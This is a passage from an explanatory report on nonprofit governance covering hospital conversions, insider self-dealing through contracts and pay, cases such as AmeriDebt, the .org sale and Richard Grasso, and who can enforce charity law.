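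| Hospital | Buyer's projected yearly return | Buyer's cost of capital | Return if the buyer cut costs by another 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byerly | 1.8% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Cape Fear | 0.6% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Hilton Head | −1.8% | 6.8% | 4.6% |
| Mary Black | −0.5% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Providence | 9.4% | 7.7% | 12.2% |

Only the Providence buyer seems to have got a bargain. When two government hospitals bought by for-profit companies are included, five of the seven buyers earned less than their cost of capital. Sloan and colleagues concluded that communities typically received more than a fair price, and they cited a federal review of 14 conversions that also found most buyers had overpaid.

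These returns are mostly forecasts, based partly on how hospitals in Tennessee had performed. An experienced hospital chain probably didn't buy Hilton Head expecting to lose 1.8% a year. The buyer may have been counting on a planned retirement community for 40,000 people nearby, which the forecast left out. If buyers knew of prospects that the researchers missed, the true returns were higher and the prices were less generous.

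Gertler and Kuan instead used actual sale prices, from an investment bank's data on 135 hospital sales between 1990 and 2000. For-profit buyers paid less per dollar of assets for nonprofit hospitals than for for-profit ones. The nonprofit hospitals also earned less, and once Gertler and Kuan accounted for earnings, the apparent underpricing was too small to distinguish from zero.

It was also too imprecise to rule out a substantial discount. The central estimate is that nonprofits sold for about 7.5% less, with a margin of error from roughly a third less to 28% more. The evidence that the market was competitive is also indirect. Prices rose in proportion to assets, as they should in a competitive market, but they would also do so if every nonprofit sold at the same discount.

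The two studies make it unlikely that hospital chains routinely bought nonprofits for a small fraction of their value. But neither study isolates deals in which a nonprofit's own managers were among the buyers. The temptation to underprice is strongest in those deals because managers who are buying shares benefit directly from a lower price, while a hospital board selling to one of several chains has little to gain from one.

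### Why nonprofits convert

Cutler and Horwitz list six reasons for hospital conversions. Hospitals may need capital or debt relief, hope that a chain will run them more efficiently, or want to avoid closing or being taken over by a local rival. Managers and doctors may gain personally. A board of business people may be comfortable selling to a business, or board members may decide that the proceeds would do more for public health outside a hospital. Cutler and Horwitz judged that financial concerns and the board's culture were the main reasons in the two hospital systems they studied closely.

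Wesley did not badly need cash. Its former directors told Cutler and Horwitz that they saw a choice between having a hospital and having a hospital plus cash. The price per bed was the highest anyone had paid at the time, and some directors also enjoyed dealing with a powerful company.

The cash from the sale of a nonprofit hospital replaces profits that the hospital would otherwise have earned for charity, so it is misleading to think of the community as getting a hospital plus cash. The community is better off only if the buyer runs the hospital better and shares the gain, or if the money does more good elsewhere. Cutler and Horwitz were struck by how little sellers considered what the buyer would do with the hospital. Directors often said that the buyer had promised to keep essential services such as emergency rooms, but the promises were unwritten or too vague.

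Goddeeris and Weisbrod likewise see the conversion contract as a way to protect services that benefit the public but lose money, which a buyer would otherwise have a strong incentive to drop.

Insiders do not always want a conversion. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that insiders tend to leave after a nonprofit hospital is taken over, and that nonprofit hospitals with poor finances are half as likely to be acquired as similar for-profit ones. Managers who expect to lose their jobs have reason to resist even a sale that would benefit the charity. So a low conversion rate does not by itself show that nonprofits are keeping their promises.

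HealthOne's history shows how these motives can mix. Its forerunner sold its Denver hospitals to the company AMI in 1985 for $173 million, and the proceeds funded a new foundation, the Colorado Trust. AMI took on too much debt and left a new hospital tower half built. In 1991 doctors and former board members formed a new nonprofit to buy the hospitals back, with a $30 million grant and a $30 million loan from the Trust. They borrowed about $217 million more, partly to finish the tower.

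Newspapers reported that insiders made substantial gains from the buyback, but the organisation denied this. It did buy legal, financial and consulting services from firms where its directors worked. It later raised executives' already high salaries by 20% to 33%, while struggling with the debt that soon drove it into the joint venture with Columbia. The Trust's board overlapped with the old hospital board, though the members involved recused themselves from the decision to help. A conversion foundation needs independent directors as much as the nonprofit did, because it holds the money that the conversion was supposed to protect.

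### What the conversion statutes require

Before the 1990s, an attorney general who opposed a conversion usually had to sue after it had happened. Many states then passed laws requiring nonprofits to give notice before converting, and the stricter laws also required approval. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2023) reports that about half the states now have laws on health care conversions, many of them passed in the late 1990s.

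Consumer Reports' *A Model Nonprofit Conversion Act* sets out what advocates wanted conversion laws to contain, though actual statutes vary and often require less. The act would cover a transfer of control over 10% of a nonprofit's assets or $5 million, whichever is less, and would count a series of related deals as one. A nonprofit converting assets worth $5 million or more would need the attorney general's approval.

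Several of the model act's conditions would make the underpricing in the health plan example harder:

- An independent appraiser must value the business as of the expected closing date.
- The attorney general must hire a separate valuation expert, at the nonprofit's expense.
- The parties must not have manipulated the value downwards.
- The sale contract must not stop the board from seeking or accepting other offers.
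- The foundation that receives the money must be independent of the buyer.

The attorney general would also have to hold at least one public hearing, publish the documents and check that insiders receive no improper benefit. In health care, the deal would have to preserve or improve access to affordable care. A court could undo a conversion that broke the rules.

The most demanding condition would require a nonprofit to show that its mission had become impossible, impractical or unlawful. Wesley, a large and stable hospital, would probably have failed that test, however good HCA's offer was. This condition would come close to a promise that the organisation will remain a nonprofit as long as it can carry out its mission.

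Herpfer and his colleagues tested whether actual state statutes affect conversions. They scored each state from 0 to 3 on whether conversions needed the attorney general's approval, whether they needed a second agency's approval, and whether large health care investments and changes of ownership needed a "certificate of need". Hospitals in states with higher scores were substantially less likely to convert. In the earlier illustration, a lower chance of conversion makes a nonprofit's promise easier to believe.

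States can also disagree over who should control the proceeds. When HCA won the bidding for Health Midwest, a nonprofit hospital system in Kansas City, with an offer of $1.125 billion, the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas both sued to remove Health Midwest's board. They settled in 2003 for one foundation in each state, with about $520 million in total. Brody remarks that no politician really wanted to stop the sale. Much of the fight was about where the money would go, and it was less clear who represented the patients' interests.

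### Whether a fair price is enough

In *Conversion from Nonprofit to For-Profit Legal Status*, Goddeeris and Weisbrod distinguish people who object to conversion itself from those who worry mainly about its terms. A defender of conversions at a fair price can say that the public keeps the full value it was owed, now held by a foundation instead of a hospital. That answers the worry about terms, but whether it also answers the objection to conversion itself depends on how hospitals behave afterwards and whether a foundation can make up for any change.

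Researchers disagree about how hospitals behave after converting to for-profit ownership. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, found that in the first year or two after conversion, more patients died, staffing fell and profits rose markedly. They did not find a similar decline when hospitals moved out of for-profit ownership. But Sloan (2002), in *Hospital Ownership Conversions*, used a national sample and found no change in deaths in hospital, though more patients developed complications of pneumonia. *Hospital 'For-Profit' Conversion* reports that Harvard researchers who studied conversions in the 2000s found better finances and no change in quality or mortality.

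The evidence on care for poorer patients is just as mixed. California Healthline's *For-Profit Conversions* describes a study of 17 Californian hospitals that for-profit companies acquired between 1980 and 1992. The study found that uncompensated care went from 2.75% to 2.91% of gross patient revenue, a statistically insignificant change. In the Carolinas and Tennessee, Sloan and colleagues found that the share of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, rose by about 20% after conversion.

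Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead because hospitals often convert when they are failing. If a hospital was about to close its emergency room anyway, conversion did not cause the closure. If it had already made deep cuts to services, new capital might help restore some of them and make conversion look good.

Herpfer and colleagues tried to solve this by using changes in state conversion laws, which affect whether a hospital converts but should not otherwise affect how it treats patients. They followed 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, 509 of which converted. Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, treat fewer Medicaid patients and provide less social work. It also led them to charge more for drugs and supplies and perform more profitable surgery, and patient satisfaction fell. Nearby nonprofit hospitals saw more emergency patients, so charities that had received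 nothing from the sale bore part of the cost.

This is the best evidence that conversion itself changes conduct, but it depends on the laws having no other effect on hospitals. Certificate-of-need rules might have one, because they also govern investment. The researchers found no sign that the laws changed competition between hospitals or ordinary merger activity, which makes this problem less likely.

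*Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, 2026) found that employment and wage spending fell at hospitals bought by private equity firms, which might be expected to cut care the most because they usually buy companies to resell them. The number of core medical staff fell only temporarily, while cuts to administrative staff lasted, especially at former nonprofits. Patients were less satisfied, but there was no evidence that more of them died or returned to hospital. Some of what a buyer cuts may therefore be perks that nonprofit insiders had enjoyed.

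When useful services disappear, a fair price may not pay to replace them. Suppose a hospital spends $8 million a year on care that loses money, and a buyer plans to end that care. If buyers pay ten times yearly profit, competition among them should raise the price by $80 million. A foundation that invests the $80 million and spends 5% of it each year can pay for $4 million of care annually, half of what the community lost. If the buyer agrees to continue the care, it will pay less, and somebody will have to enforce the agreement for as long as the care is needed.

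Foundations may not try to replace the lost care. In the Carolinas study, for-profit conversions created five foundations. Only two had to spend their money on health, and one of those planned to emphasise wellness over medical treatment. Others could support education, local business or the arts. These may be good uses of the money, but they do little for patients who relied on the old hospital's emergency room.

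A foundation has an even harder time replacing the quality of care that made the nonprofit form useful. It can pay a for-profit hospital to treat 1,000 uninsured patients and count them, but it can't easily contract for a nurse to notice that a confused patient has stopped eating, because the foundation, like the patient, can't readily check whether the nurse does so.

Nonprofits seem to care a lot about how a buyer will behave when they sell. Gertler and Kuan found that nonprofit sellers charged other nonprofits 43% less than the price of a comparable for-profit hospital. At that discount, a seller that could get $100 million from a chain would accept $57 million from another charity, perhaps because it trusted the buyer to keep treating the poor. Nonprofit and public buyers also got the best bargains in the Carolinas study. Gertler and Kuan's estimate comes from only 24 sales, and some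 of the discount may reflect poor bargaining. But if even half of it was meant to preserve the mission, sellers gave up more than a fifth of the price for something that a cash sale to investors would have ended.

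## How can value leave a nonprofit that never converts?

A nonprofit hospital that turns down every buyer can still pass its surplus to insiders through their pay or contracts with companies they own. Conversion laws mostly don't cover these payments, because the hospital stays under the same control. The payments look like ordinary expenses in the hospital's accounts, so a donor may notice only that its costs are high.

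### How a contract carries profit out

Suppose a nonprofit school collects $20 million a year in fees and spends $18 million, including $1 million to rent a building from its founder's company at the market rate. The school must keep its $2 million surplus. If the founder's company raises the rent to $3 million, the surplus disappears and the company's profit rises by $2 million. The founder can take that as a dividend, although the school has distributed nothing.

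Service contracts work the same way. If the founder's company spends $4 million a year running the school's admissions and charges $6 million, the extra $2 million leaves the school as part of the fee. A fair fee can be harder to establish than a fair rent, because there are usually similar buildings to compare, but there may be no other company selling quite the same bundle of services.

A founder can also become the nonprofit's lender. Suppose the founder owns a school worth $50 million and sells it to a new nonprofit for $80 million, accepting an IOU at 6% interest instead of cash. The nonprofit owes $30 million too much and pays $1.8 million a year in interest on that excess. A founder who sells to a nonprofit and goes on running it wants a high price, unlike managers who buy a nonprofit's business and want a low one.

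These deals threaten the nonprofit's promise more than perquisites do, because they give the insider cash. In the earlier illustration, cutting quality yielded 100, the insider counted the personal cost as 60, and perquisites were worth 40 cents on the dollar to the insider. If a share s of the money reaches the insider's own company and the rest pays for perquisites, the insider gains 100s + 40(1 − s). This exceeds 60 when s is more than one third, so the insider then cuts quality even if the nonprofit can never convert.

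But many related-party deals are good for the nonprofit. A founder may rent a building to a new charity for less than a commercial landlord would charge, or lend it money when banks won't. This is the main argument against banning such deals outright.

### What the law asks of these deals

State law gives directors a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the nonprofit's interests ahead of their own. A director with a stake in a contract should disclose it and leave the decision to colleagues who have none, and a court can undo an unfair deal. New York's attorney general relied partly on this duty in suing the National Rifle Association and its leaders. OpenAI insiders who have holdings in companies that deal with OpenAI face the same kind of conflict. Brody thinks charity regulators should concentrate on self-dealing and leave business judgments to boards, though she concedes that the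 two are sometimes hard to separate. The duty works poorly if the colleagues who approve a deal owe their seats to the person who profits from it.

Congress set stricter rules for private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company. Since 1969, federal tax law has banned most sales, leases and loans between these foundations and their insiders, even at a fair price. The ban does not apply to public charities, such as hospitals and colleges.

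The rule against private benefit is wider than the rule against inurement because it also covers outsiders. It bars a charity from serving anyone's private interests to a substantial extent. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Profiteering in a Non-Profit Industry* (2005) cites a 1989 case in which the Tax Court refused exemption to a school for political campaign workers because the people it served were all aligned with one party. In another case, *est of Hawaii* (1979), the court refused exemption because a for-profit company had benefited substantially from the nonprofit's operation, and it declined to treat the size of the payments as the critical question.

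A charity can fail this test even if it pays fair prices, which helps when nobody can say what a fair price would be. But the usual penalty is loss of exemption, which hurts the charity. Insiders themselves pay the tax on excess benefits, but the IRS must still show that they received more than they gave.

Joint ventures raise a different difficulty because their investors are entitled to profits. In Revenue Ruling 98-15 (1998), the IRS described two imaginary hospitals that each put their whole business into a company owned jointly with investors. In both cases the investors' share of the profits was proportional to what they had put in, but the IRS concluded that only one hospital could stay tax-exempt.

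| | Stays exempt | Loses exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The nonprofit chooses three of five members | Each side chooses three of six |
| Purpose | The company must put the community's health ahead of profit | The company has no such duty |
| Management | An independent firm, whose contract both sides must agree to renew | The investor's subsidiary, which can renew its own contract |
| Top executives | No ties to the investor mentioned | Both previously worked for the investor |

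HealthOne's venture in Denver had an equally divided board and a management contract with Columbia, so it looked much like the hospital that fails, except that HealthOne had a veto. A veto lets a nonprofit block a plan to close the emergency room, but not start a free clinic.

The courts accepted the emphasis on control but left its limits uncertain. In *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999), the Tax Court denied exemption to a nonprofit whose only activity was its part in a surgery centre that a for-profit partner effectively controlled. In 2003 an appeals court sent to trial the case of St. David's, a Texas hospital system that shared a board equally with HCA, and a jury found for the hospital system the next year. In 2004 the IRS also accepted a venture owned equally by a university and a company, where the venture was a small part of the university's activities and the university controlled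 the teaching.

### Colleges that kept paying their former owners

Between January 2011 and August 2020, 59 American for-profit colleges became nonprofits, nearly all by selling themselves to tax-exempt organisations. These conversions run in the opposite direction from those of hospitals and health plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined them in *IRS and Education Could Better Address Risks Associated with Some For-Profit College Conversions* (2020). A college might convert to gain the better reputation of a nonprofit, access to state grants or a lower tax bill. It could also escape the rule requiring for-profit colleges to get at least 10% of their revenue from sources other than federal student aid.

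GAO had enough information to check 57 of the sales for insiders. In 17, the college's former owners or officials held leading positions in the nonprofit that bought it, either before the sale or as soon as it closed. These 17 colleges received nearly $1.8 billion of the $2.3 billion in federal student aid that went to the whole group in 2018–19.

GAO examined five colleges with insiders, chosen because they seemed risky. At all five, a former part-owner stayed on as president or chief executive after the sale. In each sale, the nonprofit paid nothing up front and owed the seller the entire price. Former owners made further loans to four of the colleges, leased property to two and sold services to three. One president owned companies that provided a wide variety of services to the college.

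At one college, the loan payments to the president, who was also the former owner, equalled whatever cash the college had available. The president would therefore receive more in a good year and less in a bad one, as a shareholder does, rather than the fixed amount an ordinary lender receives. Unlike a shareholder's claim, the loan ends once the college has repaid it, but an inflated purchase price would make repayment take longer. Officials said the college first had to hold back agreed reserves and had not yet repaid any principal.

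The prices were also hard to check because four of the five colleges consisted mostly of intangible assets, such as a brand name, accreditation and relationships with students. One of them later wrote off a substantial part of what it had paid for, citing, among other things, a more pessimistic view of future regulation. By contrast, in five randomly chosen sales without insiders, the buyers paid mostly for tangible assets, and four of the five paid at the time of sale without borrowing.

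The Department of Education scores colleges' financial health each year. All 16 insider-led colleges with available scores passed in the year before the sale, and 15 failed in the year of the sale. Among the 40 colleges without insiders, 36 had failed beforehand, and 26 passed afterwards. The Century Foundation's *Dubious Conversions of For-Profit Colleges* treats the insider-led colleges' worse performance and the insiders' continuing role as signs that profits may be reaching former owners. The scores are weak evidence of this because the department's formula leaves out intangible assets, so a college that borrows to buy a good brand at a fair price will also see its score fall. Selling to an unrelated nonprofit did not guarantee success either. One such nonprofit bought 20 colleges, and 17 of them eventually closed.

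GAO did not audit any college to find out whether insiders had improperly benefited. Officials at all five colleges said they had used independent experts and that insiders had stayed out of negotiations where they had a conflict of interest. Some former owners later forgave part of what the colleges owed them. An honest seller might do this to help a struggling college, but a seller who had overcharged could also afford to do it.

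There is firmer evidence that the IRS checked these deals poorly. GAO found 11 applications for tax exemption that disclosed plans to buy a college from insiders, and the IRS approved two of them without seeing a price or an appraisal. Both applicants had promised to pay no more than fair value, and IRS officials considered that sufficient. Seven of the 17 insider deals needed no application because the buyer was already exempt. Exempt organisations' annual form has no box for reporting the purchase of a for-profit business, so the IRS could not easily pick out these buyers for audit.

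The Department of Education makes its own decision about whether to treat a college as a nonprofit for student aid. Its earlier reviews did not focus on whether insiders would benefit, but it became stricter after one application worried officials. In 2019 it refused to treat Grand Canyon University in Arizona as a nonprofit, although the IRS recognised the university as a charity. The university paid 60% of its tuition and fee revenue to its former parent company for services. Higher Ed Dive reports that one of the department's concerns was that Brian Mueller, the university's president, was also the company's chief executive and a shareholder in it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the department had applied the wrong legal standard and told it to reconsider. A regulator may therefore lack the authority to act even when it thinks a contract gives away too much.

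### Credit counselling agencies and their processors

Credit counselling agencies advise people who cannot pay their credit card bills. Many also run debt management plans, in which the client makes one monthly payment and the agency divides it among the creditors. For decades most agencies were small nonprofits that charged little. In 2002, members of their long-established trade association still asked an average of $23.09 to start a plan.

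Andris Pukke ran an agency in Maryland until 1996, when the state ordered it to close because it was for-profit. That year his wife, Pamela Pukke, organised a nonprofit agency called AmeriDebt. In 1999 AmeriDebt spun off its processing of clients' payments into DebtWorks, a company Andris Pukke owned. People from AmeriDebt and friends of Pukke set up more nonprofit agencies, and DebtWorks ended up with 11 agencies as customers.

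According to the Senate subcommittee, these agencies generally asked new clients for a "contribution" of 3% of their debts, or $750 from someone who owed $25,000. Jolanta Troy, a divorced mother of two who owed $30,000, sent AmeriDebt $783, believing it would go to her creditors. AmeriDebt kept the money, and she went bankrupt later that year. She told senators, "Because AmeriDebt said it was a non-profit, I thought I could trust them."

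Hospital patients and parents often don't notice whether a provider is a nonprofit, but AmeriDebt used its sales script to make sure its clients knew. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, testified in 2004 that some credit counselling agencies used their nonprofit status to appear trustworthy and attract clients, then charged them large fees. This is the adulteration that Ortmann and Schlesinger predicted. More than 810 such agencies applied for tax exemption between 2000 and 2003, after Congress exempted charities from a new law on credit repair firms.

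DebtWorks had nearly $109 million in revenue between 1999 and 2002. Pukke then formed a new company to take over its business, and DebtWorks's managers and some industry outsiders bought him out for $43 million, mostly on credit. Over roughly the same period, his brother Eriks went from earning about $51,000 at AmeriDebt to earning $85,000 as president of an affiliated agency. The buyout price was about 500 times that higher salary, so anyone who looked only at the nonprofits' payrolls would have missed where the money went.

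The subcommittee suggested that the agencies might be breaking tax law even if DebtWorks charged them market prices, because they seemed to exist largely to bring it business. The IRS (2006) reached a similar view of much of the industry. It had begun auditing 63 agencies that together earned more than half of the industry's revenue. In all 41 audits it had finished by May 2006, it had revoked the agency's exemption, proposed revoking it or ended it in some other way. Exemptions had also become much harder for new agencies to get, and the IRS had approved only three of about 100 applications it had reviewed since 2003.

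A determined insider could avoid that screening. Between 1998 and 2003, Amerix, another payment processor, proposed starting a credit counselling agency to almost 30 colleges and universities. An agency that began under a college's existing exemption did not have to apply to the IRS, just as an exempt organisation did not have to apply when it bought a for-profit college.

The FTC sued AmeriDebt, DebtWorks and Pukke in 2003, alleging that they had deceived nearly 300,000 people. In a settlement announced in 2006, Pukke accepted a permanent ban from credit counselling and gave up nearly all his assets, without admitting that he broke the law. The settlement allowed for up to $35 million in refunds and included a suspended judgment of $172 million. The FTC eventually returned about $17 million, and class actions were to provide another $7 million or more. Clients therefore got back roughly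 $24 million, less than a quarter of what DebtWorks had taken in. In the earlier illustration, a small chance of enforcement was enough to deter an insider who expected to lose everything. Enforcement would have to be much more likely to deter an insider who expected to lose only this share.

### A sale that an outsider could stop

Public Interest Registry is a Pennsylvania nonprofit that runs the internet's .org addresses, which many charities use. In November 2019 its parent, another nonprofit called the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The sale would have converted the registry into a for-profit company, and the two sides announced this openly.

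The Internet Society stood to gain from the sale. The registry had given it about $48 million in 2018, while spending 4.5% a year of a $1.135 billion endowment would have provided about $51 million and made it less dependent on a single business. For the investors, an 8% return on the same $1.135 billion would have required about $91 million a year from a registry with revenue of nearly $95 million before costs. The investors must have expected growth, lower costs or higher prices, and the limit on .org prices had been lifted a few months before the sale.

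The sale needed the consent of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, because the registry ran .org under a contract with ICANN. ICANN could refuse only on reasonable grounds. It asked the registry for more information three times, held a public forum and heard from California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who urged it to reject the sale. EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) quotes him as saying, "Little is known about Ethos Capital and its multiple proposed subsidiaries." Becerra supervised ICANN, a Californian charity, but not the Pennsylvania registry.

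ICANN rejected the deal in April 2020. It objected in its *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) that the deal would leave the registry with $360 million of debt, taken on to benefit the Internet Society and the investors rather than .org's users. Ethos had offered those users commitments in place of the protections that came with the registry's nonprofit status, but ICANN would have had to enforce many of these commitments by contract. Murphy (2020) reported in *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* that Ethos called the decision a dangerous precedent.

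The sale needed approval from somebody who had the right to refuse, could demand documents and would receive none of the money. The refusal may have cost the Internet Society a good price, and the users might have done perfectly well under Ethos. But an inflated rent or processing fee seldom needs approval from anyone with those powers and no stake in the payment. AmeriDebt could sign its contract with DebtWorks on the same day it sold DebtWorks its assets, and AmeriDebt's clients had no right to see either document.

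### What counts as reasonable pay

Insiders who own no outside companies can still draw money from a nonprofit as salary. Federal rules define a reasonable salary as what similar organisations, including for-profit companies, ordinarily pay for similar work.

A board can protect itself by having members with no conflict of interest approve pay in advance, rely on suitable data about comparable jobs and record their reasons at the time. The IRS must then presume the pay is reasonable unless it can produce enough evidence against the data. For a charity with receipts under $1 million a year, pay figures from three similar organisations are enough.

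The procedure makes it harder for an executive to dictate a salary, but it can also raise pay overall. Suppose every hospital board pays its chief executive 5% more than the previous year's average. Each board can show that it paid close to the going rate, but the raises increase the average that boards use the next year, and pay rises by 63% in ten years without any change in the executives' work.

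Pay above a reasonable amount can trigger the tax on excess benefits under section 4958 of the tax code. A separate tax, under section 4960, applies to high pay whether or not it is reasonable. Since 2018 most nonprofits have owed a 21% tax on pay above $1 million for each of their five highest-paid employees and anyone previously among them. In 2025 Congress extended the tax to practically all employees, for tax years beginning after 2025. Pay for providing medical care, such as a surgeon's fees for operating, does not count.

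A university that pays its president $3 million owes $420,000 in tax under section 4960. The university pays the tax itself, so if the board doesn't cut the salary, students and donors bear the cost of both. Mullen (2024), an undergraduate thesis on leading private colleges, found no effect of the tax on the pay of their top five executives. This is weak evidence, and it predates the tax's expansion.

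### Richard Grasso and the New York Stock Exchange

New York's attempt to recover pay from Richard Grasso shows how hard it is to challenge a salary that a board has approved. Grasso was chairman and chief executive of the New York Stock Exchange, then a nonprofit owned by the brokers and firms that held its 1,366 seats. In August 2003 the exchange disclosed that he would receive $139.5 million in deferred pay and retirement benefits. The committee that set his pay included executives of firms that the exchange regulated. He resigned within weeks of the disclosure.

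New York law allowed nonprofits to pay only reasonable compensation, and the attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued in 2004 to recover much of the money. In 2006 a trial judge ordered Grasso to return a large part of it. The state then lost on appeal, for two reasons that had little to do with whether the pay was reasonable.

In four of the claims, the attorney general sought repayment from Grasso only because the amount was too high, without proof that he had done anything wrong. New York's highest court dismissed those claims in June 2008. The legislature had given the attorney general specific powers over nonprofits' directors and officers, but generally required him to prove bad faith or knowledge. The court held that he could not avoid that burden by relying on older common-law claims.

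A lower appeals court dismissed the remaining claims the following week. The exchange had become part of a for-profit company in 2006, during the case. The court held that the attorney general no longer had authority to pursue the claims under nonprofit law, since any money he recovered would go to a business and its shareholders. The state did not appeal, and Grasso kept the money. The conversion had ended a claim over what he received as an insider before it, even though he had left long before the conversion and had not arranged it.

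### Whether pay follows the money

If people take a nonprofit's surplus out through pay, pay should be higher where the nonprofit has more money that nobody is watching. Several studies have found this pattern, though each result could have other explanations.

*The Problem of Nonprofit Executive Pay* (Galle and Walker, 2015) examines the pay of private college and university presidents, using a sample of 387 institutions over ten years (Galle, 2015). Average pay rose by 50% after inflation between 1998 and 2007. Executive pay at large public companies was roughly flat over the same period, so the general cost of managerial talent does not explain the increase. In 2010, 36 presidents had packages of more than $1 million.

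Galle and Walker found that presidents earned less at colleges where current gifts made up a larger share of revenue. They think donors keep pay down because they can stop giving, and they also found that lower donations followed excessive pay. Tuition brings in money without the same scrutiny, and they note that presidents may therefore have a selfish reason to raise it. Total tuition income rose by about 40% over the period.

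Religious colleges also paid less. That could mean their supporters object more readily to high salaries, or just that their presidents care less about money, as Galle and Walker acknowledge. The result for donations is harder to explain in other ways, though colleges that depend on gifts may differ from richer ones in ways the data do not capture.

An endowment is another source of money that doesn't depend on donors' continuing approval. Core, Guay and Verdi, in *Agency problems of excess endowment holdings in not-for-profit firms*, found that nonprofits with more endowment than they seemed to need paid their chief executives more, and their officers and directors as a group. These nonprofits also spent less on their programmes, which is some evidence against the explanation that the higher pay went to better managers.

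*Boards, Executive Excess Compensation, and Shared Power* (2013) links above-average pay to poor performance, but only at nonprofits where the chief executive was the only executive. Other executives with some power may restrain a chief executive as well as a board does.

*Regulating CEO Pay* (Babenko, Bennett and Sen, 2021) provides the most useful estimate of what insiders gain by influencing their own pay. It uses data on 14,765 nonprofits from 2009 to 2017, during which New York passed a law limiting chief executives' say over their own pay. Their pay fell by only 2% to 3%, or $10,000 to $15,000 on a salary of $500,000. They did not seem to work less hard, and donations, volunteering and revenue increased. Some of the earlier pay was evidently unnecessary, but the amount was small at a typical nonprofit. The law may not have removed all of the executives' influence, since board members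 who owe their seats to the chief executive can be generous even when the chief executive takes no part in the decision.

### How much of a surplus pay can take

Galle and Walker found that bigger organisations pay more, as others have found for companies. But pay grows more slowly than size. A company that is 10% larger typically pays its chief executive about 3% more. If nonprofits follow the same pattern, one that grows tenfold will roughly double its chief executive's pay, while its surplus may grow tenfold or more.

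Three invented nonprofits show how this affects the share of a surplus that insiders can take. In each, the board pays its executives a third more than their work is worth. That is far above the 2% to 3% in New York, but the board could perhaps still defend it with well-chosen comparisons.

| | Small charity | Hospital | Very profitable enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly surplus before overpayment | $80,000 | $25 million | $1 billion |
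| Fair pay for all executives | $120,000 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Overpayment | $40,000 | $3.3 million | $16.7 million |
| Share of surplus taken | 50% | 13% | 1.7% |
| What a 20% owner would earn | $16,000 | $5 million | $200 million |

At the small charity, a salary can give the founder almost everything that ownership could. The founder takes half the surplus in cash, which is more than the one-third share at which an insider in the illustration starts to cut quality. That decision depends on how much of each additional dollar of surplus the founder can take. A board that bases pay on what other charities pay may pass on none of it, but a founder who dominates the board could take a good deal.

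Executives at the hospital and the larger enterprise can become rich while taking little of the surplus, but the money stops when they leave their jobs. An owner with a fifth of the hospital could sell that stake for $50 million all at once, at a price of ten times yearly profit. Owners can also leave shares to their heirs and profit from growth after they retire.

The stock exchange offers a real case for comparing pay with conversion. Grasso's $139.5 million, accumulated over his career, was among the largest sums an American nonprofit has paid anyone. When the exchange became a for-profit company in 2006, its former members received 70% of the shares. The market valued the company at more than $10 billion on its first day of trading, so the members' shares were worth at least $7 billion, about fifty times what Grasso got. The members were entitled to the shares because the exchange had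 existed for their benefit rather than for charity.

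## Who can enforce the rules, and how often do they?

If a company's directors overpay its chief executive, a shareholder can usually sue them on the company's behalf. A charity has no shareholders, and in most states only the attorney general can sue its directors on the public's behalf. The charity's promise therefore depends heavily on whether the attorney general's staff notice a problem and decide to act.

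### Why attorneys general hold most of the power

American states took this arrangement from England, where courts began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century and the attorney general gradually became their main guardian. Carlson and Calder (2018), in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, explain that state attorneys general inherited the power to sue but not routine powers to gather information. In 1943, New Hampshire became the first state to require charitable trusts to register and report. Attorneys general can now ask courts to recover diverted money, remove directors or dissolve a charity.

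Courts have usually refused to let donors sue, on the ground that a gift is absolute and leaves the donor no right to enforce. They have also refused to let the people a charity serves sue, because that group is large and hard to define. In both cases they also feared many harassing lawsuits. Hansmann thought that calling a gift absolute merely defined the problem away. In his view, a nonprofit makes an implicit contract with its patrons, and a donor has much the same interest as any other buyer in seeing that contract kept.

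Suppose a donor to a hospital discovers that the hospital rents offices from its chairman at three times the market rate. The donor can write to the attorney general, but if the attorney general does nothing, the donor usually has no other recourse.

### Who else can sue

A charity's directors can sue their colleagues for breaching their duties. A dissenting director is often the best-placed person to do so, having seen the contracts and heard the discussion, but the other directors can often vote her off the board. California's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who has already sued may continue the case after losing her seat. The ruling doesn't help a charity whose directors all owe their positions to the insider who is taking its money.

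Some states also let a nonprofit's members sue. But many charities have no members, and Hansmann pointed out that New York's statute seemed to let each nonprofit decide who counts as a member.

The Uniform Trust Code lets the person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it. By 2018, 31 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some version of the code. Most charities are corporations, though, and their donors have weaker rights. One dispute in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI was whether a donor could sue.

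Courts sometimes make an exception and allow suits by people with a "special interest" in a charity. The standard example is the current minister of a particular church, who can sue over a trust that supports whoever holds that position. In the 1970s a few courts applied the exception much more broadly. A federal judge in Washington let patients sue the trustees of a nonprofit hospital over mismanagement and self-dealing, and Alabama's Supreme Court let students, staff and faculty demand an accounting from the leaders of a private college.

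Hansmann thought these courts were moving towards abandoning the general rule, but most courts did not follow them. More than thirty years later, Sugin (2013) wrote in *Improving Charity Governance with Advance Rulings* that only attorneys general had undisputed standing, and that courts commonly dismissed other people's suits for lack of standing. Even a successful suit may not achieve much. For example, when the Washington patients won, the judge ordered the hospital's future trustees to read his opinion.

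A private person can also sue as a relator, which means suing with the attorney general's permission. California's attorney general can grant this permission to someone who wants to challenge the misuse of a charity's assets. The relator normally pays the costs, and the attorney general can take over the case or drop it at any stage. Relators can make up for a shortage of state lawyers, but not for an attorney general who doesn't want the case brought. Not all states allow relators.

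### What Hansmann found in 1981

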